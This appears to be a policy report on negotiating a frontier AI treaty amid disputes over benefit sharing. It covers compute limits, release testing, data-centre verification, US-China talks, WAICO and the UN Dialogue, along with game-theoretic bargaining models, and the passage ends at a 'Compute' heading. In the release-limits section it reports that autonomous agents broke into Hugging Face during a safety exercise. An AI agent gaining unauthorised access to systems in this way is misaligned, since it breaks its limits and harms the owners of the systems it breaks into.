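# Negotiating an International Frontier AI Treaty When States Dispute How Benefits Are Shared

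## What a frontier AI treaty would limit, and what states want in return

A frontier AI treaty would be an agreement among states under international law to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the development of stronger ones. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. Governments have produced declarations, a UN discussion forum, a cooperation organisation led by China, and an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other of serious incidents, but none of these restricts what a developer may build.

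Much of the difficulty comes from inequality between states. A few states hold most of the world's compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems), and companies in those states own the strongest models and collect most of the profits. A state without compute or strong models may give up its chance to catch up if it signs a treaty limiting AI development, so its government will want something in return. A state with a long lead will also want a reason to stop.

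### What a treaty could restrict

A limit could apply to the training of a model, to its release, or to the data centres that do the work.

A training limit would cap the compute used to train a model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. That total is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, carry out about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, unless its maker shows otherwise. A treaty could set a threshold of this kind and forbid or license any run above it. Such a limit is attractive because inspectors can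 count chips. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. A training limit also doesn't restrict the compute developers spend on letting a finished model reason for longer.

A release limit would oblige developers to test a model before outsiders can use it and to hold it back if it proves dangerous. The limit matters most for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter it, and no government can recall the copies. Twenty-two political leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a September statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. A release limit would not cover incidents that happen before release, which included some of the year's worst. In one, nearly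 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, according to a Reuters report that VOA cited.

States would need to verify that others were keeping to the treaty's limits on data centres. Each would declare its large sites and admit inspectors or monitoring equipment, and an undeclared site would count as a breach. A register of sites would miss remote use, because a customer in one country can rent chips in another. The US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November 2026 to restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to the Global Times article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A treaty would probably need to track who uses the chips as well as where they are.

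These limits would burden different states. A compute ceiling near today's frontier would, at least at first, restrict developers in the United States and China and hardly anyone else. Limits on release would also hurt countries whose firms build on weights they download free from abroad, and inspection would burden a state building its first large data centre.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

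Delegates first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Governments then sign, which usually signals support and an intention to consider joining. Signing itself creates one duty under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties. A signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it has joined or made clear that it will not.

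A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. After getting whatever approval its constitution requires, the state sends a document giving its formal consent to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. (Some treaties let states "accept" or "approve" instead, with the same legal effect.) The treaty enters into force once it meets its entry-into-force threshold, the number or kind of states that must ratify before it binds anyone. From then on, each state that has ratified is a party and must meet its obligations to the other parties. States that haven't ratified owe nothing under it. In the United States, a president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty in this form, so a president may sign one that never binds the country.

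The newest agreement in the field sets up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body proposed by China. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, after a vote of its legislature's standing committee, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia used acceptance instead of ratification. Its prime minister signed a decree and told the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, Vesti reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force for all its members, because Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области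 ИИ*, gave 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree. The treaty's published aims include no limit on anyone's AI, yet nearly four months passed between the signing and the first ratification.

### Benefit sharing and three separate quarrels

Benefit sharing means deliberate measures that give other states a share of AI's gains, in the form of compute, access to models or money. Some proposals put it in the same agreement as the safety rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), recommended a single framework with annexes that would pair a common method for evaluating frontier models with equitable access and technical capability across regions. How far such a bargain could go depends on which of three disputes it is meant to settle, and people often treat the three as one.

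The United States and China each care about the gap between them, so a measure that helped both equally would not settle their dispute, and the leader would see a measure that narrowed the gap as a loss. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after his September summit with President Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", that it was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he was not looking to open the technology up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. Money or model access would do little to settle the dispute, since each side would want assurance that the other was not using a pause to overtake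 it.

States with frontier developers and states without them disagree about access and dependence. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimated that the United States held about 75% of global AI compute in late 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%, leaving about 5% for everyone else. Uppsala University (2026) described the resulting choice between adopting foreign systems, whose controllers can restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, and limiting adoption, which risks leaving a country permanently behind. A US order in June 2026 cut off foreign access to two models. The Uppsala memo proposes that mid-sized economies pool compute, energy, talent and data to build frontier models together. A treaty with a low compute ceiling could prevent them from doing so.

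This dispute is also about who writes the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, most of them in the global South, were party to none.

Governments also have a dispute with companies, because a treaty binds states while private firms own most frontier models. A government that promises foreigners access to a model, or a share of its income, is promising something it does not own, and it must legislate or pay to deliver. Safety duties also depend on companies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Washington and Beijing could not run even an incident hotline without first requiring their own companies to report incidents. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil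 rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the dispute with companies should come first. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of the firms, not of the technology. In his view, a world agreement would take years while the firms carried on, whereas European and American authorities could enforce existing law against them now. His point about time is strong, but enforcement in Europe and America does not reach developers in China, and it gives nothing to countries that lack the technology.

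Settling one of these disputes can make another worse. If American firms built data centres in third countries to meet demands for access, Chinese companies might rent time on them. Washington already seems to worry about this, judging by its November rules on remote access. An American negotiator who promised compute abroad would therefore face objections at home from those who want to protect the American lead.

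### Where US-Chinese talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit produced the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the two sides also agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The agreement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

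Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested some of the missing details. Triolo thought a likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. The governments would have to agree on a threshold and would probably need technical staff to handle notifications. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly. None of them expected talks on comprehensive governance. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

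On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two sides would also exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In the much vaguer Chinese accounts, Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials held a separate working session of the Dialogue in November.

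The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi therefore added a spoken understanding about military decisions, but nothing on training, release or data centres. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect the day they met, according to the analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

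### The Call for Control, the UN Dialogue and WAICO

Other governments have proposed going further. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, with signatures from the leaders of 20 states and the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to carry out testing and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

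The Call is not binding and gives no figure for any threshold. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among its signatories at launch, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they propose to spread scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation across regions. That would help a government judge a foreign model, but it would not give it a data centre or a place among the developers.

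The forum with the widest membership is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding decisions. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* notes that the Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

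The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw convergence. The first is that AI holds promise for development, provided that countries gain capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The third is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter throughout a system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four is a limit on frontier development. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

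In the consultation before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online. The UN's own account of the session (United Nations, 2026) gives the same total of more than 1,500 written submissions but no ranking by group, so the claim still lacks confirmation from a UN document. The ranking would fit the Dialogue's mandate, which the United Nations says includes building "capacity in high-performance computing" in developing countries. If the ranking is accurate, governments may still care about safety, but a text about safety alone would leave out their first priority.

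China has made that concern the centre of WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the global South. A foreign ministry spokesman said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for those countries. Members have begun to make requests. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official demanded fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to computing power and AI models. How much China will provide is not yet known.

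WAICO's 29 original signatories included no G7 or EU member states, The Business Times noted in *Waico*. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join. Observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains from China, according to UA.News in *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. But the camps overlap, since Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July and its president signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call in September.

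### What states asked for at the United Nations in September 2026

World leaders spoke about AI in the General Assembly's annual debate and at a Security Council meeting the same week. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the Western AI powers and China. The statements show that a simple division between rich and poor states, or between cautious and eager ones, describes governments' positions poorly.

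Türkiye came nearest to asking for a treaty. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged states to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados set a procedural condition, saying that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." This leaves room for a bargain, since Pakistan does not reject restraint itself but objects to restraint that leaves a few countries or companies in control of access.

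Other states named what they want, and some hinted at what they could offer. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of Congo said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". She backed a proposed fund for capacity-building and linked AI infrastructure to her country's critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa similarly linked its minerals to an African role in setting the rules. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access.

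Nigeria, India and Argentina would be harder to bring in, for different reasons. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" and listed health care, education and agriculture among the intended uses of AI. Access to technology might soften that position. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. A ceiling that froze present positions would conflict with that claim, and access to somebody else's model might not compensate for it. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to government control over AI innovation in principle, so a larger share of the benefits would not answer his objection. He said such control meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and that Argentina would commit itself not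 to regulate in advance.

The United States' refusal matters most. Trump has declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as VOA reported in November, though in Shenzhen he also said that "we have to watch it". His government has accepted a bilateral warning channel, so it rejects global rules but not every arrangement with a rival. That openness helps a frontier AI treaty only a little, because the United States is an essential state, meaning that the treaty cannot achieve its purpose without it. If it refused to join, the treaty would not bind the state that holds, on the 2025 estimate, about three quarters of the world's AI compute.

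## Why states can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all

Governments may fail to conclude a frontier AI treaty even if it would leave all of them better off. A bargaining problem, in the sense used by the mathematician John Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling, arises when all sides would prefer any of several agreements to none but disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation starts with such a problem, because there are many ways to write a treaty. For example, a limit on compute could be the same for every state or proportional to what each already has.

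### The no-deal outcome and the surplus

A state's no-deal payoff is what it expects to get if negotiations fail. The state will not accept less than this, since a government that expects 8 without a treaty has no reason to sign one that gives it 7. The surplus is the treaty's total value minus the sum of all the states' no-deal payoffs. If the surplus is positive, the treaty's value can be divided so that every state is better off. If it is negative, any division leaves at least one state worse off, and that state is right to refuse.

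Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for dividing a surplus between two sides. Let x and y be the shares they receive from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their no-deal payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two gains:

(x − d₁) × (y − d₂)

Suppose a treaty is worth 20 in total. Without it, the state that leads in AI would get 8 and its follower would get 4, so the surplus is 8. If the two states choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains, each gains 4, since 4 × 4 = 16 while 5 × 3 = 15. The leader therefore receives 12 and the follower 8. If the leader's no-deal payoff rises to 14, the surplus falls to 2 and the split becomes 15 and 5. The treaty is still worth 20, but the follower gets 3 less because the leader's alternative to a deal has improved.

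Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The two sides leave no value unused, and sides in identical positions get equal shares. The outcome does not depend on the scale each side uses to measure its payoffs, and removing options the sides would not have chosen does not change it. Later theorists mostly disputed the last condition, since the best result a side could have hoped for may affect what it can reasonably claim.

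Nash's rule always produces an agreement when the surplus is positive, which is a more serious problem for treaties. It assumes that each side knows the other's no-deal payoff. The example also assumes that states can transfer value to each other like money, which doesn't describe a military or technological lead well.

### When only one side knows its no-deal payoff

Now suppose the leader's no-deal payoff is either 8 or 14, with equal odds, and only the leader knows which. The follower still gets 4 without a deal. The follower makes one final offer, and the leader accepts anything that at least matches its no-deal payoff.

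If the follower offers 8, the leader accepts half the time. The follower keeps 12 if the leader accepts and falls back on 4 if the leader refuses, so its expected payoff is 8. If it offers 14, the leader always accepts, but the follower keeps only 6. The follower therefore does better by offering 8, even though half the time the leader refuses and the two states lose a treaty that had a surplus of 2. The follower would offer 14 only if it thought the chance of facing the stronger leader was above three in four.

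If the leader announces that its payoff is 14, the follower has no reason to believe it, because a leader with a payoff of 8 would gain from making the same announcement. A government could try to prove its AI lead by showing a rival its unreleased models or training methods, but that might help the rival catch up.

This failure depends on the offer being final. If the follower could make a better offer later, a leader with a payoff of 8 would wait for it, and the follower would gain little by starting low. The Coase conjecture describes the extreme case, in which bargainers agree immediately as the loss from waiting between offers approaches zero. Fearon notes that it holds only if one side makes all the offers, the side making them has no private information, and both sides know that a deal would benefit them. The United States and China each know things about their own AI programmes that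 the other doesn't, so long delays remain possible even if both can keep making offers.

### Conflict over which efficient deal to choose

States can also disagree when they know each other's payoffs. In a 1991 article on global communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined disputes along the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements under which no state can gain unless another loses. He argued that scholars had concentrated on how states reach the frontier and had neglected their struggle over which agreement on it to choose.

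Krasner found that national power decided the outcome when states negotiated over global communications. States formed no common regime for radio broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was lopsided and they disagreed about basic principles. They did form regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could decide alone how to divide the benefits. The rules of those regimes changed as national capabilities changed.

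Defenders of international institutions accepted much of this. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, observed that Krasner disagreed with them about emphasis, not logic, as Krasner had acknowledged. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, had already argued that conflict over shares can make institutions more useful. When many states could settle on any of several deals, an institution can make one stand out, so that each government expects the others to choose it. Fearon objected instead to Krasner's question of whether conflicts over shares were more common than problems of cheating, because most agreements involve both. States must choose a deal before they can enforce it.

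Krasner's evidence comes from one industry and may not apply to AI. A powerful state can sometimes impose a technical standard by adopting it and leaving others to follow. The United States couldn't get China to restrain its developers this way, because limiting only American developers would leave Chinese developers free to overtake them. In this respect, a frontier AI treaty looks more like dividing the radio spectrum, where stations interfere with each other unless governments agree, though American power would still affect the treaty's terms.

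### Why a long future can delay agreement

Many theorists expected a long "shadow of the future" to help states cooperate. States that deal with each other for years can punish cheating later, so they have less reason to cheat now. Fearon agreed that a long future helps with enforcement but argued that it also makes states bargain harder over the terms.

His model has two states and two possible deals. State 1 gets x per year under the deal it prefers and y under the other, while State 2 gets 1 − x and 1 − y. In the bargaining phase, each state waits for the other to concede. Until one does, State 1 loses c₁ per year and State 2 loses c₂ because they have no agreement. Both discount the future at rate r, so a low r means they care a great deal about later years.

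Once a state concedes, the enforcement phase begins. A state that cheats gets a per year, which is more than it would get by complying, until the other notices and responds after a delay of Δ. Cooperation then ends for good. A deal that gives a state z per year is worth keeping for that state if

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where c is the state's own yearly cost of having no cooperation. Patience and fast detection make the condition easier to meet. A poor share makes it harder, because a state with little to lose from the deal has more reason to cheat.

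In the bargaining phase, patience has the opposite effect. The reward for holding out is the difference between the two deals over all future years, or (x − y)/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. If neither state concedes at once, the average wait for an agreement is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

With x = 1, y = 0, yearly costs of 5 for each state and a discount rate of 10%, the average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63%. Halving the discount rate doubles the wait. Fearon also worked out a version in which each state's costs lie between 1 and 2, and each knows its own costs but not the other's. The average wait is then about 1.08 divided by the discount rate, or almost 11 years at 10%. States with lower costs hold out longer, and their willingness to wait convinces the other side that they are strong.

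Fearon applied the argument to the early Cold War. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Dulles accepted the costs of an arms race because he expected Moscow to give way first. Trade negotiators have also held out. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out.

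These cases fit the model but do not test it, since Fearon chose them as illustrations. He also acknowledged that discount rates are hard to measure and that real negotiators can usually propose more than two deals. If both sides know each other's payoffs and can offer any compromise, standard models predict immediate agreement. Long delays are possible again if the sides have private information, but there is no single theoretical prediction for that case.

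*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tests this more broadly, using a random sample of agreements on different issues. Open-ended agreements took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. This supports Fearon's argument and suggests that an AI treaty with an expiry date might be quicker to conclude. But governments choose which agreements get an end date, and they may choose the ones that were easier to negotiate anyway.

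A deal can come sooner when more than two states are negotiating, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out too long. France and Germany threatened to do this to Britain in the 1980s, when talks on the Single European Act stalled. The threat works only against a state that the others can do without. In talks on a treaty limiting frontier AI, the United States and China would have little reason to fear it, but a middle-sized state might.

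Fearon's model also makes the lack of serious talks hard to interpret. Governments that expect cheating to go undetected have no reason to bargain seriously, though they may still sign something vague. Washington and Moscow spent six years arguing over a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union. In 1963 they settled for a ban that each could monitor from outside the other's territory, which left out underground tests. The limited US-Chinese agreements on AI could therefore reflect a dispute over terms, doubts about verification, or the lack of any deal that would benefit both, and the public record does not show which.

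### Uncertainty about one's own future position

Oran Young, another political scientist, was more hopeful about agreements meant to last. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he set out a model he called institutional bargaining. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger explain in *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (1996) that Young's negotiators are unsure what options exist and what each would bring them, so they spend more of their effort looking for joint gains than they would if they were dividing a known set of payoffs.

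Young also borrowed the idea of a "veil of uncertainty", behind which states know who they are today but can't predict how a set of rules will affect them over time. A government that might be either a buyer or a seller of advanced AI in 20 years has some reason to want access rules that are fair to both. Young's later article *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes this veil from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their own place in society.

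Young thought agreement was also more likely if the sides could find an option they all considered fair, if that option was simple, and if capable individuals led the talks. A shock could help by reminding negotiators of their common interest, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole did in 1985.

Young and Gail Osherenko organised six case studies of environmental and resource issues in the Arctic to test hypotheses of this kind. The researchers found evidence against only two hypotheses, each in one case. But states failed to form a regime in only one of the six cases, the one on Arctic haze. Young and Osherenko themselves called the project a beginning, and Hasenclever and colleagues point out that a study with so few failures cannot properly explain why some negotiations fail and others succeed.

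Fearon and Young seem to disagree about long-lasting agreements because they make different assumptions. Fearon assumes that states know which deal favours them, so a longer agreement raises the stakes. If states don't know, as Young assumes, a longer agreement gives them more reason to protect themselves against bad luck. Which argument applies to AI depends on how confident the leading governments are that they know which deal favours them.

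Uncertainty does not encourage compromise if each side expects to win. The United States and China currently seem too confident for Young's argument to help much, given Trump's claim of a clear lead and McGuire's view that China believes it can catch up. Suppose that winning a race is worth 20, losing is worth nothing, and each state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 14 without a deal, for a total of 28, so no division of a treaty worth 20 can satisfy both, even though at least one state must be overestimating its chances.

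### Two laboratory experiments on shared danger

In experiments, researchers can change one condition at a time, which historians of treaties cannot do. Two experiments on climate cooperation address inequality and uncertainty about danger.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg, Kallis and colleagues put 240 students into groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose that money.

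The researchers fixed the payments in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, every student paid €2 a round and had €34 left. In the unequal groups, three students paid €4 a round and had €28 left, while the other three paid nothing and still had €40. In half of the groups, students could announce how much they planned to pay, but they didn't have to keep to it.

Without announcements, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached the target. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal groups did. Inequality therefore seemed to do much less damage when students could communicate. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the richer students tended to close the gap by paying more, and signalled early that they would. With only ten groups in each condition, differences of three or four groups could have arisen by chance.

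Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied 400 students in groups of ten. After exchanging non-binding proposals and pledges, the students could contribute chips to prevent a catastrophe. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips and that each member would otherwise lose €15. Others knew how many chips they needed, but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A third set of groups knew the size of the loss, but only that they needed between 100 and 200 chips. The remaining groups were uncertain about both.

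Groups generally cooperated well when they knew the threshold, even if they did not know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Each of the more expensive chips cost its owner €1 to contribute and returned €0.05 to every member. If a group had exactly 150 chips and knew it needed them all, a student who withheld one would save €1 and lose €15. If the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth about €0.15 to the contributor, or €0.20 with the direct return, so each student had reason to keep the chip, even though contributing it was worth about €2 to the group of ten, twice what it cost.

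The experiments are better evidence about which incentives cause trouble than about how likely an AI treaty is to succeed. Because the researchers assigned students to conditions at random, they could see how a change in the rules affected behaviour, but not how often states behave the same way. A student decides alone, risks a few tens of euros and is done when the experiment ends. A government answers to legislatures, armed forces and companies, may believe that the danger would fall mainly on others, and has years to revise a bad agreement.

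If the result on thresholds carries over to AI, it is a bad sign for a treaty, because nobody knows how much compute or what level of capability would make a model catastrophically dangerous. Governments could still choose a figure to give negotiators something definite to agree on. But a developer just above that figure could reasonably argue that one more training run would add little to the danger.

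### Delay and the price of a leader's consent

A state benefits from delay if it expects its no-deal payoff to rise. In the earlier example, the leader's share of the treaty's benefits rose from 12 to 15 when its no-deal payoff rose from 8 to 14. A leader that expects its lead to grow can therefore gain by waiting, and so can a follower that expects to catch up. States without frontier developers have less to gain from waiting if they become more dependent on foreign models in the meantime.

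Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analysed when two rival powers would join an AI treaty. The hardware in question is a proposed processor, fitted to AI chips, that could prove to other states how the chips had been or would be used. In their model, each power gets 1 from a treaty that keeps the two roughly equal. If they race instead, the winner gets W, the loser gets 0, and a catastrophe in which both get 0 occurs with probability p. A power whose chance of winning is q does better under the treaty if

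W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie use W = 1.5 and p = 10% as reasonable example values. They based the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. With these values, a power should join only if its chance of winning a race is below about 74%. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to about 56%.

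Aarne and Petrie add that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join, but this requires values other than W = 1.5 and p = 10%. With those values, the leader expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, more than the 1 it would get from the treaty. They suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make up the difference. The laggard would still be better off, because it expects only 0.27 from racing and would gain 0.73 from an equal treaty.

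A leader that gives up a probable victory may ask the laggard for compensation, which reverses the usual picture of rich states paying poorer ones to accept restraint. The laggard might offer tighter inspections of its own data centres, a ceiling that preserves part of the lead, or concessions on another issue. A state with no chance of winning the race can still ask the leader for access or money if the treaty depends on its chips, minerals or cooperation.

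Promises of compensation can reduce the total benefit. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a game of chicken in which the total payoff is highest if the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver can make a binding promise to pay the second an enormous sum if that happens. Swerving then becomes so expensive for the first driver that they will certainly go straight, and the second has to swerve. The promise works as a threat, and the total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

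Geffner and colleagues prove that players can avoid this problem in almost all games of this type by taking small steps. The players make capped promises in rounds and continue only if everyone agrees, so a player who tries to exploit the process gains little before the others stop. A leader and a laggard could likewise exchange limited concessions one at a time. However, the researchers prove only that a good outcome is possible, not that the players will find it, and they assume that promises are binding, while states have no court that can reliably enforce them.

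### Disagreement about the size of the danger

Greater danger makes racing less attractive, which increases the surplus from a treaty. The table applies Aarne and Petrie's formula, with W = 1.5, to a leader that has an 80% chance of winning. The treaty is worth 2 in total, 1 to each power.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Leader's payoff from racing | Laggard's payoff from racing | Surplus from a treaty |
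|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

The leader stops needing compensation once the danger exceeds about 17%. Above one third, it would prefer the treaty even if it were certain to win. (The paper gives this last limit as 1/W, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/W.)

The two powers may disagree about which row of the table applies. A leader that puts the danger at 5% will want at least 0.14 in compensation, but a laggard that puts it at 35% will think racing is worth only 0.78 to the leader and may take the demand for a bluff. The less worried government has the stronger bargaining position, whether or not its estimate is correct, because it is more willing to go without a deal. This gives it a reason to understate its concern.

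Disagreement about the odds can also remove the surplus. Suppose winning is worth 2. The leader puts its chance of winning at 95% and the risk of catastrophe at 1%, so it expects 1.88 from racing. Its rival puts its own chance at 40% and the risk at 5%, so it expects 0.76. Together they expect 2.64, which is more than the 2 that the treaty offers. If they agreed on the estimates, a race could not be worth more than 2 to them in total, and any risk of catastrophe would leave a surplus.

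The model probably makes a treaty look somewhat too attractive, because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be dominated by a human rival than destroyed by AI. If so, racing is worth more than it is in the model, and the danger has to be greater before a confident leader will sign.

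## What could be shared: computing power, model access and money

AI's gains come as chips, services and company profits. These mostly belong to private firms and are harder to divide than the gains in bargaining models, which the sides can usually split as they like. What a frontier AI treaty could offer a hesitant state therefore depends on the kind of benefit.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) group what governments and companies can share by stage of production: the resources that go into building AI, access to the finished systems, and the money those systems earn. The motive for sharing may be to speed up growth in poorer countries, to help those countries control their own technology, or to win partners, for instance by offering benefits to states that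 accept safety rules. A treaty's sponsors would be trying to win partners, but the states they approach may want growth or control over their own technology, and will judge the offer by those aims.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as distributing AI's opportunities and gains fairly "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The second and third can conflict because some of the technology that poorer states want is also needed to build dangerous models.

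A negotiator would want to know what each benefit costs and whether it spreads the capability that the treaty is meant to limit. They would also want to know whether the giver can withhold it from states that don't join, because a benefit that states get anyway gives them no reason to join, and whether the giver can cut off a party that breaks its promises.

### Compute

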